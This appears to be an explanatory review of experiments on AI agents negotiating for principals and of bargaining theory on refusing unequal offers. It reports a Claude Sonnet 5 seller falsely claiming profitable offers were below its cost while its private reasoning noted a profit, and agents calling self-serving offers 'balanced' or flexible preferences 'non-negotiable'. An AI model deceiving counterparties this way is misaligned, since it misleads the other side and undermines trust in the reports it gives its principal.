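With two messages and full information, this is an ultimatum game with live offers. GPT-5.1 played it almost exactly as theory predicts for players who care only about money. In completed deals, sellers got 97.3 percent of the surplus on average when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they responded to one. In the desk sale, 0.4 percent would be 24 cents out of $60. With coarse information, sellers got 68.8 percent when they made the offer and 27.4 percent when they responded to one.

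Full information helped proposers, who could work out the lowest offer that would still give the responder a gain. It also let responders see how unequal the offers were, but they still accepted offers that gave them almost nothing.

However, the instructions told the agents to maximize their own money and stated that there was "no additional reward for agreement, equality, fairness, or the other agent's payoff". The result shows that GPT-5.1 can follow such an instruction when it faces a very unequal offer, but not how it would respond without that instruction.

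### More agreement, less equal deals

To measure how evenly agents divided the surplus, Erdogan and colleagues used a score based on the two sides' shares. If one side gets share *s*, the score is

4 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

An equal split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. The $90 desk scores 4 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.56.

Full information sometimes produced more deals but made them much less equal. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70 percent of negotiations with coarse information and 93 percent with full information. The average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80 to 100 percent, while its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal would score 0.17 if one side received about 4 percent of the surplus.

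The effect also depended on how much surplus there was. If the cost is 35 and the value is 41.4, only prices in a narrow range benefit both sides, and agents that know just one of the figures can easily miss it. Full information helps them find a deal. When the surplus is large, they are likely to find a deal anyway, so the exact figures are mainly useful for deciding how much to demand. In pairs of different models, full information improved the results for every pair when the surplus was small. When it was large, every pair that included GPT-5.1 did worse. (The researchers score an impasse as zero in these comparisons and average over both roles, so the results don't show which model in a pair came out ahead.)

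Longer negotiations made deals more equal for most models. The table gives the average scores for completed deals under full information and the smaller share that would produce each score.

| Model | Score, two messages | Smaller share | Score, six messages | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.83 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.06 | 1.5% | 0.83 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 6% | 0.92 | 36% |

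Theory doesn't predict this change. With six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, in the fifth message. Neither agent loses money by waiting, so if both care only about money, backward induction predicts that the starter gets almost everything whether there are two messages or six.

Grok 4.7 came close to this prediction, at least as a seller. In six-message negotiations that they started, its sellers got 98.7 percent of the surplus. GPT-5.1 also seemed to use the last offer to its advantage. Under full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer in the fifth message, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse information. In 13 of those 17 cases, the agent demanded more than in its previous proposal.

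The more equal deals are harder to explain, since the agents' instructions gave no value to fairness. The models may account for the power of a last offer when it is their only move but fail to plan for it several messages ahead, particularly since Erdogan and colleagues had them reason little before answering. The agents may also have settled on the midpoint between the cost and the value, an obvious compromise once both sides know the two figures. Or the second agent may have refused low offers and waited for better ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check which offers the agents refused and whether they still refused such offers in the last message.

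Giving the exact figures to only one side did not reliably help that side. In the two-message game, informed sellers gained when they made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the informed seller's average gain was no higher than under coarse information for nine of the ten models. A responder that can't make a counteroffer can use its knowledge only to refuse, which leaves it with nothing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the buyers in these games had less information than they had in the coarse condition.

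### Accepting losses and refusing gains

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that would have lost it money, even though it always knew its own cost or value. It did so in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of 90 with coarse information and none with full information. A safeguard in the experiment blocked all 13 attempts.

In one case, the buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated that it would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should reject the offer. The buyer concluded that it should reject the offer in 11 of the 13 cases, and in the other two it wrongly described the deal as profitable.

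The prompt's response format may have contributed to the problem. It put the decision first and the explanation last, so the model may have calculated its gain only after deciding. Researchers could test this by reversing the order. Reversing it would also be an easy fix for developers, although a separate program that checks each deal against the principal's limit would be more reliable.

In another negotiation, between a Claude Sonnet 5 seller and a GPT-5.1 buyer, the seller refused a profitable final offer. The seller's cost was 22.4 and the item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, but each side knew only its own figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, though in its private explanation it noted a profit of 2.6. The buyer treated the claim as true in its own private explanation and raised its offer to 26. The seller again claimed that this was below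 its cost, and the talks failed.

That last offer would have given the seller 3.6 of a surplus of 4.2, or 86 percent, so the refusal can't have been a reasonable objection to getting too little, though the seller couldn't know how large its share was. The seller may have been trying to stay consistent with its earlier claim. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this one example doesn't establish that the seller meant to deceive or that the false claim changed what the buyer did.

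An informed agent can sometimes challenge a misleading claim about fairness. In a separate game, two copies of GPT-5.1 exchanged resources and could see each other's exact values. One called its counteroffer "more balanced" even though the offer raised that agent's share of the gains from 27 to 93 percent. The other objected, and they settled on a more equal exchange. Without the exact values, the second agent would have had little basis for objecting.

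### How full information can stop trades

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer named the most it would pay and each seller the least it would take, without seeing anyone else's price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price.

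In the coarse version, the agents saw how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In the full version, they also saw the exact figures. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Coarse information (%) | Full information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
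| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Full information lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. As sellers, all ten models asked for more above their costs, and as buyers, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered less relative to their values. In the desk example, a bid of $80 and an asking price of $60 lead to a sale at $70. If the buyer learns that the seller's cost is $40 and bids $55, while the seller learns that the buyer's value is $100 and asks for $85, there is no sale and they lose the entire $60 gain.

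These failures happened because each agent tried to take more of a gain it knew existed, and together they asked for more than the whole gain. They were not refusals of unequal offers, since no agent saw an offer before choosing its price.

The better-informed side benefited here, unlike a responder in the two-message game. In a smaller test with four models, sellers' share of the gains rose when only sellers saw the exact figures and fell when only buyers did. Each side can use the figures to set its price, rather than only choosing between accepting an offer and getting nothing.

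In the resource-exchange game, Claude Sonnet 5's total gains rose from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum when agents learned each other's exact values instead of just their order of preference, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 98 to 91 percent. In the markets where the second GPT-6 Sol agent had better opportunities than the first to take a larger share, the second gained 11 percentage points and the first lost more than 22. The first agent often accepted the worse terms even though it could calculate how much each offer gave the second.

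With four of the models, the researchers also gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximize the combined gains. The mediator proposed one exchange, which each agent privately accepted or refused. When the mediator had the exact values, the combined gains came close to the maximum. With less information, the agents did better by talking to each other directly.

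### Knowing what the other side wants

A buyer might also learn which terms matter most to the seller without learning the seller's reservation price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether agents can use this kind of information to get themselves a better deal in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026).

The agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. Each agent had randomly chosen priorities. Depending on the condition, one side, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. An informed seller could, for example, offer a warranty that cost it little in exchange for a higher price. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with a large Qwen3 model from 2025 and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

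When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. In its reasoning, the seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early in the negotiation. But it tended to concede what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return.

The summary did make the two sides slightly better off in total. Cosentino and colleagues scored each side's result from 0 (the point at which it would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The combined score rose from 1.096 when neither side had the summary to 1.148 when both did. The final terms depended much more on the first price either agent named than on what the agents valued. Requiring each agent to plan what it would give up and ask for in return did not make the deals more efficient.

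The informed sellers in this experiment gave away more, while many of Erdogan's informed agents demanded more. The difference may come from the kind of information they had. An agent that knows the other side's cost or value can work out how far to push the price. If it knows the other side's priorities, it can see what would please them, and a model that tends to be helpful may simply offer that. But the two experiments also used different models and instructions, so checking this explanation would require testing the same model with both kinds of information.

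## Should an agent that bargains for someone refuse unequal offers?

In a single anonymous deal, an agent should usually accept any offer that leaves its principal better off, because refusing costs the principal money and gets nothing in return. The case for refusing unequal offers is stronger when other bargainers know the agent's policy and believe it will follow it, since they then have a reason to offer more. A middle course is to refuse unequal offers just often enough that other bargainers don't profit from making greedy demands.

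### The case for accepting

If the buying agent in the van sale refuses the final price of $9,900, its principal loses a $100 gain. The seller loses $900, but none of that goes to the buyer. If the two sides never meet again and nobody else hears about the refusal, refusing can't improve later offers either.

People who refuse unequal offers may at least enjoy punishing someone who treated them badly. When an agent refuses for a principal, the principal gets that satisfaction only if they care about it and find out what happened. An agent that refuses $100 also gives up the principal's money rather than its own.

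Some principals would still want the agent to refuse. People differ widely in what they accept, and an agent that accepts $9,900 serves someone badly if they would rather give up $100 than let a stranger take $900. The agent shouldn't guess which they prefer, since it can ask before the negotiation starts. Most firms would probably say they want the $100.

Another reason to accept unequal offers is that an agent that tries to refuse them will also refuse some fair offers by mistake if it doesn't know the lowest price the seller would take.

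### How a known policy changes the offer

So far, we have treated the offer as fixed. But a seller that asks for $9,900 presumably expects the buyer to accept. If it expected a refusal, it would have a reason to ask for less.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to make concessions. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe a buyer who simply claims that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost them over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the claim has become true. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. (Schelling allows for one exception, a seller so enraged that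 they keep the house out of spite.)

Using an agent can have the same effect. Schelling points out that a principal can give an agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see them. If the selling agent can see that the buying agent cannot pay more than $9,500 for the van, its best reply is to ask for $9,500. The buyer's gain rises from $100 to $500 without the buying agent having to refuse an offer.

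This argument doesn't require the limit to be fair. A limit of $9,100 would earn the buyer $900 if the seller gave way. But the seller can make a commitment too. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. They can trade if both insist on half the surplus, but not if both insist on 60 percent. Schelling also argues that it is hard to believe anyone would refuse to go below an odd figure, so a commitment is more convincing when it rests on a principle or a round number, and an equal split rests on both.

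A bargainer can also commit by putting a reputation at risk. Schelling gives the excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." Suppose that refusing $100 today would raise the buyer's gain in a later deal from $100 to $500. Ignoring delay, the buyer gains on average by refusing if the chance of a later deal is more than one in four. Likewise, the patient learning agent refused $2 when doing so raised later offers to $5.

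This works only if other people see both what the bargainer demanded and what the bargainer finally accepted. They usually see neither when two firms' agents make a private deal.

AI agents might have an advantage here. If thousands of buyers use the same agent, sellers meet it repeatedly and can learn its limits, even if each buyer appears only once. But the buyer whose deal fails loses money, while later buyers get the better offers. Strict AI responders had a similar effect on the offers other players received in Song and colleagues' simulations. A company that sells such an agent would be spending some customers' money to benefit others, and it should tell its customers this.

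### Can an AI agent make its policy believable?

In principle, computer programs can make very credible commitments because other programs can read their code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. They used mathematical logic to design programs that read each other's code before choosing. These programs can cooperate with each other even if their code isn't identical, and they never cooperate with a program that betrays them.

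A language model is much harder to inspect. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them how it will answer an offer of $9,900. Showing the other side the agent's instructions helps only if they can confirm that the agent is using those instructions and will obey them. They also have little reason to trust what the agent says about itself, since agents in earlier experiments called flexible preferences "non-negotiable" and claimed that profitable prices were below their cost.

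A marketplace could help make each agent's limit firm by publishing it and running a separate program that blocks any deal outside it. The user would have to give up the power to change the limit during the talks. In one of Schelling's examples, a buying agent's limit is firm because the board of directors can't meet again for several months. If the selling agent knows that the buyer is easy to reach, it can hold out for $9,900 and wait for the buyer to give in. A firm limit is therefore hard to combine with close user involvement, which raised agents' earnings in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

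Later economists have developed Schelling's idea. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models a bargainer's ability to commit as coming from the cost of backing down, which depends on what the two sides have demanded. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who hires an intermediary and wants the contract both to motivate the intermediary and to give the seller an advantage over the buyer. How the agent is rewarded affects both. Schelling notes that some agents' pay depends more on reaching a deal than on its terms. An AI agent rewarded by its developers for closing deals would have the same weakness, and an opponent who knew this would have little reason to believe its threats to walk away.

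### Refusing just often enough

An agent that refuses every offer below half loses the whole deal even when the other side honestly believes it deserves slightly more than half. A blog post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), proposes a milder policy.

In Yudkowsky's example, two players get 8 points each if they don't cooperate and 12 each if they cooperate fully. One player insists on a deal that gives it 14 points and the other 9. The second player would gain a point by accepting, but he thinks it should refuse, because otherwise anyone who knows its policy will offer it only deals like this. He thinks it should also refuse a deal that gives it 11 and the other player 13, for the same reason.

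But it can safely accept 10 points for itself and 11 for the other player. The other player would have received 12 from the fair deal, so it has gained nothing by demanding more. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one.

This seems impossible in the ultimatum game, where any money the responder doesn't get goes to the proposer. Yudkowsky later got around the problem by having the responder accept a greedy demand with a probability that leaves the proposer, on average, with slightly less than a fair share.

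Suppose the players are dividing $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. If the proposer demands *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/*d*. The proposer then earns on average *d* times this probability, or just under $5. If the proposer demands $8, the limit is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. When the responder accepts 62 percent of the time, the proposer averages $4.96 and would have done better to ask for $5.

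| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Responder's average earnings | Average amount lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | Just under 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | Just under 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A small disagreement about what is fair therefore prevents fairly few deals. If the proposer thinks $6 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas they would never reach one if the responder refused anything below half.

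Once the proposer has demanded $8, the responder would still earn more by accepting, which gives it $2 for certain instead of an average of $1.25. The rule benefits the responder only if it lowers the proposer's demand. If the proposer asks for $5 instead of $8 because of the rule, the responder earns $3 more than it would by accepting every offer.

The mix of strict and lenient people in the ordinary ultimatum game has a similar effect on proposers, although no individual has to choose at random.

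### What the rule takes for granted

The rule protects a responder only if the proposer knows that the responder follows it. Suppose one responder in five accepts everything, the rest follow the rule, and the proposer can't tell them apart. Demanding $8 then earns the proposer about 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = $5.60 on average, which is more than the $5 it is sure to get from an equal split.

To make the demand unprofitable again, the other responders would have to accept it less than 53 percent of the time. If half of all responders accept everything, that figure falls to 25 percent. If more than five in eight accept everything, the rest can't make the demand unprofitable even by always refusing. This would be a serious problem if many agents behaved like GPT-5 mini, which settled for almost nothing in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment.

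The agent also has to choose at random. Language models often answer the same prompt the same way, so one told to accept 62 percent of the time might accept every time. A separate program could draw a random number for it, but other bargainers would still need evidence that the agent follows the rule. They would have to see roughly 150 answers to the same demand to distinguish a 62 percent acceptance rate from 70 percent.

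In a longer negotiation, a proposer can exploit an agent that applies the rule to each offer separately. The proposer first demands $9, which the agent accepts about 56 percent of the time, and offers an equal split if the agent refuses. The proposer earns about $7.20 on average. The agent can avoid this by rejecting greedy early offers and applying the rule only to a final offer. It then has to judge whether an offer really is final, which is difficult when the other side may be bluffing.

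The rule also requires the agent to know the total. The desk was worth $100 to the buyer and cost the seller $40, so an equal split means a price of $70 and a gain of $30 each. At a price of $90, the seller gains $50, so a buyer that knows the seller's cost accepts just under 30/50, or 60 percent, of the time.

A buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost has to estimate it. With the earlier estimate of $55, it accepts a price of $90 about 64 percent of the time. A seller whose cost is $40 then earns about $32 on average by asking for $90, more than the $30 it would get from a fair price, so the rule no longer deters it from asking for too much. A seller whose cost is $80 loses more than a third of its sales at $90, even though that price is an equal split.

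Yudkowsky points out that the other side's alternatives matter too. If someone else has offered $9,850 for the van, the seller gains only $50 by selling it for $9,900, while the buyer gains $100. A buyer's agent that didn't know about the other offer might refuse the deal, even though the buyer would get two-thirds of the gain.

### When both agents think they are being fair

Yudkowsky's rule starts from an assumed fair split, and he doesn't claim to know how to find it. For money, half seems the natural choice, but other answers are often reasonable too.

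Suppose two firms can save $10,000 a year by sharing deliveries, and one of them ships 70 percent of the parcels. Its agent treats a division by volume as fair and asks for $7,000. The other agent treats an equal division as fair. If each refuses anything less than its fair share by its own standard, the firms lose the whole $10,000, even though neither agent asks for more than that share. Under the graded rule, the smaller firm's agent would accept $3,000 about 71 percent of the time, so the firms would still lose nearly $2,900 on average.

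Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), for agents that different companies train separately. In one of their games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

Three reasonable standards give different answers:

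- Choosing B gives the highest total, 5 instead of 4.
- Choosing S is best for the player who gets least, who receives 2 instead of 1.
- Tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The product of these payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed choice, and some economists use this product to choose between deals.

An agent that maximizes the total payoff will choose B, and one that looks after the worse-off player will choose S, so both get nothing when they play each other.

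Stastny and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning, then paired them with agents from separate training runs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse when both had learned the same standard, and much worse when they had learned different ones.

In a more complicated game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some mistook a partner's moves for cheating and punished the partner, who was following a different impartial standard. An agent that punishes unfairness by refusing offers could make the same mistake. These simple agents couldn't talk to each other, but language models might avoid some of these failures by explaining why they think a split is fair.

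As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tested an agent with a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes the partner only for behavior that it recognizes as cheating. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If the smaller delivery firm's agent would accept either an equal split or a split by volume, and the larger firm's agent accepts only a split by volume, the smaller firm always gets $3,000. Stastny and colleagues found no way to avoid this trade-off. They also assumed that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which is often untrue in real negotiations.

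A later post, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), similarly extends Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't treat as exploitation.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested instead that each side should get the share that the other side thinks it deserves. The larger delivery firm would get $5,000, the smaller one would get $3,000, and the remaining $2,000 would go to neither. The smaller firm would do better than under the graded rule, which would give it about $2,100 on average, and the larger firm would do no worse. Neither agent can gain by exaggerating what it deserves, because its claim affects only the other side's payment.

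That is also the proposal's weakness. Another commenter pointed out that an agent has no incentive to be generous and could claim, at no loss to itself, that the other side deserves very little. The firms would also be tempted to divide the leftover $2,000 afterward, which would bring back the original disagreement.

### Do people mind when a model refuses for someone?

A refusal policy could damage a principal's reputation if people thought that machines should not turn down human offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people think this, with 2,658 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate different decisions were and could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the results measure what people believe others approve of.

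Overall, participants in the American experiment didn't rate refusing an offer in the ultimatum game as significantly less appropriate when a language model did it on someone's behalf than when a person did. They rated the model's refusals of the lowest offers slightly worse, but these differences weren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

People were stricter about how models divide money. In the British experiment, participants judged the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. They still considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they rated both low offers and equal splits lower when a model made them for someone than when a person did.

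Participants also thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half when a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. People may also feel that refusing a generous offer from a machine is less rude.

The ratings don't show what people would do with their own money at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but the researchers cite an experiment in which people did refuse low offers from an AI more often. In earlier experiments with simple computer proposers, people refused them less often. Participants also judged a stranger's agent, so we don't know how they would feel if their own agent turned down $100 for them.

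### Lower offers to players labeled as AI

An agent may face unequal offers more often than a person does, because people seem to offer less to AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The points lost value over time, so delay hurt everyone. Groups played ten rounds, and one round determined each player's bonus.

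The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision in the experiment. Players didn't know how their own position appeared to others. Any difference in treatment should therefore come from the label rather than from how AI agents bargain.

In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 that players labeled as human earned. When players labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave the human opponent an average of 3.3 points and the AI opponent 2.4.

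Players labeled as AI were also left out of deals slightly more often, but that explains only about 29 percent of the gap. The other 71 percent comes from worse terms in the deals they joined. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players acted independently, and told others that they might be acting for a person. The gap was £0.148 per round when the AI might be acting for a person and £0.160 when it wasn't, although we might expect people to be fairer when a person would receive the money. There may still be a small difference between the two, but the experiment gives little reason to think that mentioning the principal would solve the problem.

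Whether an agent should refuse more offers depends partly on why people offered AI players less. If they expected AI players to accept less, a known policy of refusing low offers could correct that expectation. If they thought AI players deserved less, refusing might only annoy them. Godazgar and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the gap in offers didn't clearly change over the ten rounds.

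Refusing is also a weaker threat in a group of three. In the van sale, the seller needs the buyer's agreement, but in the three-player game, if a player labeled as AI holds out for a third of the points, the other two can divide all 12 between themselves.
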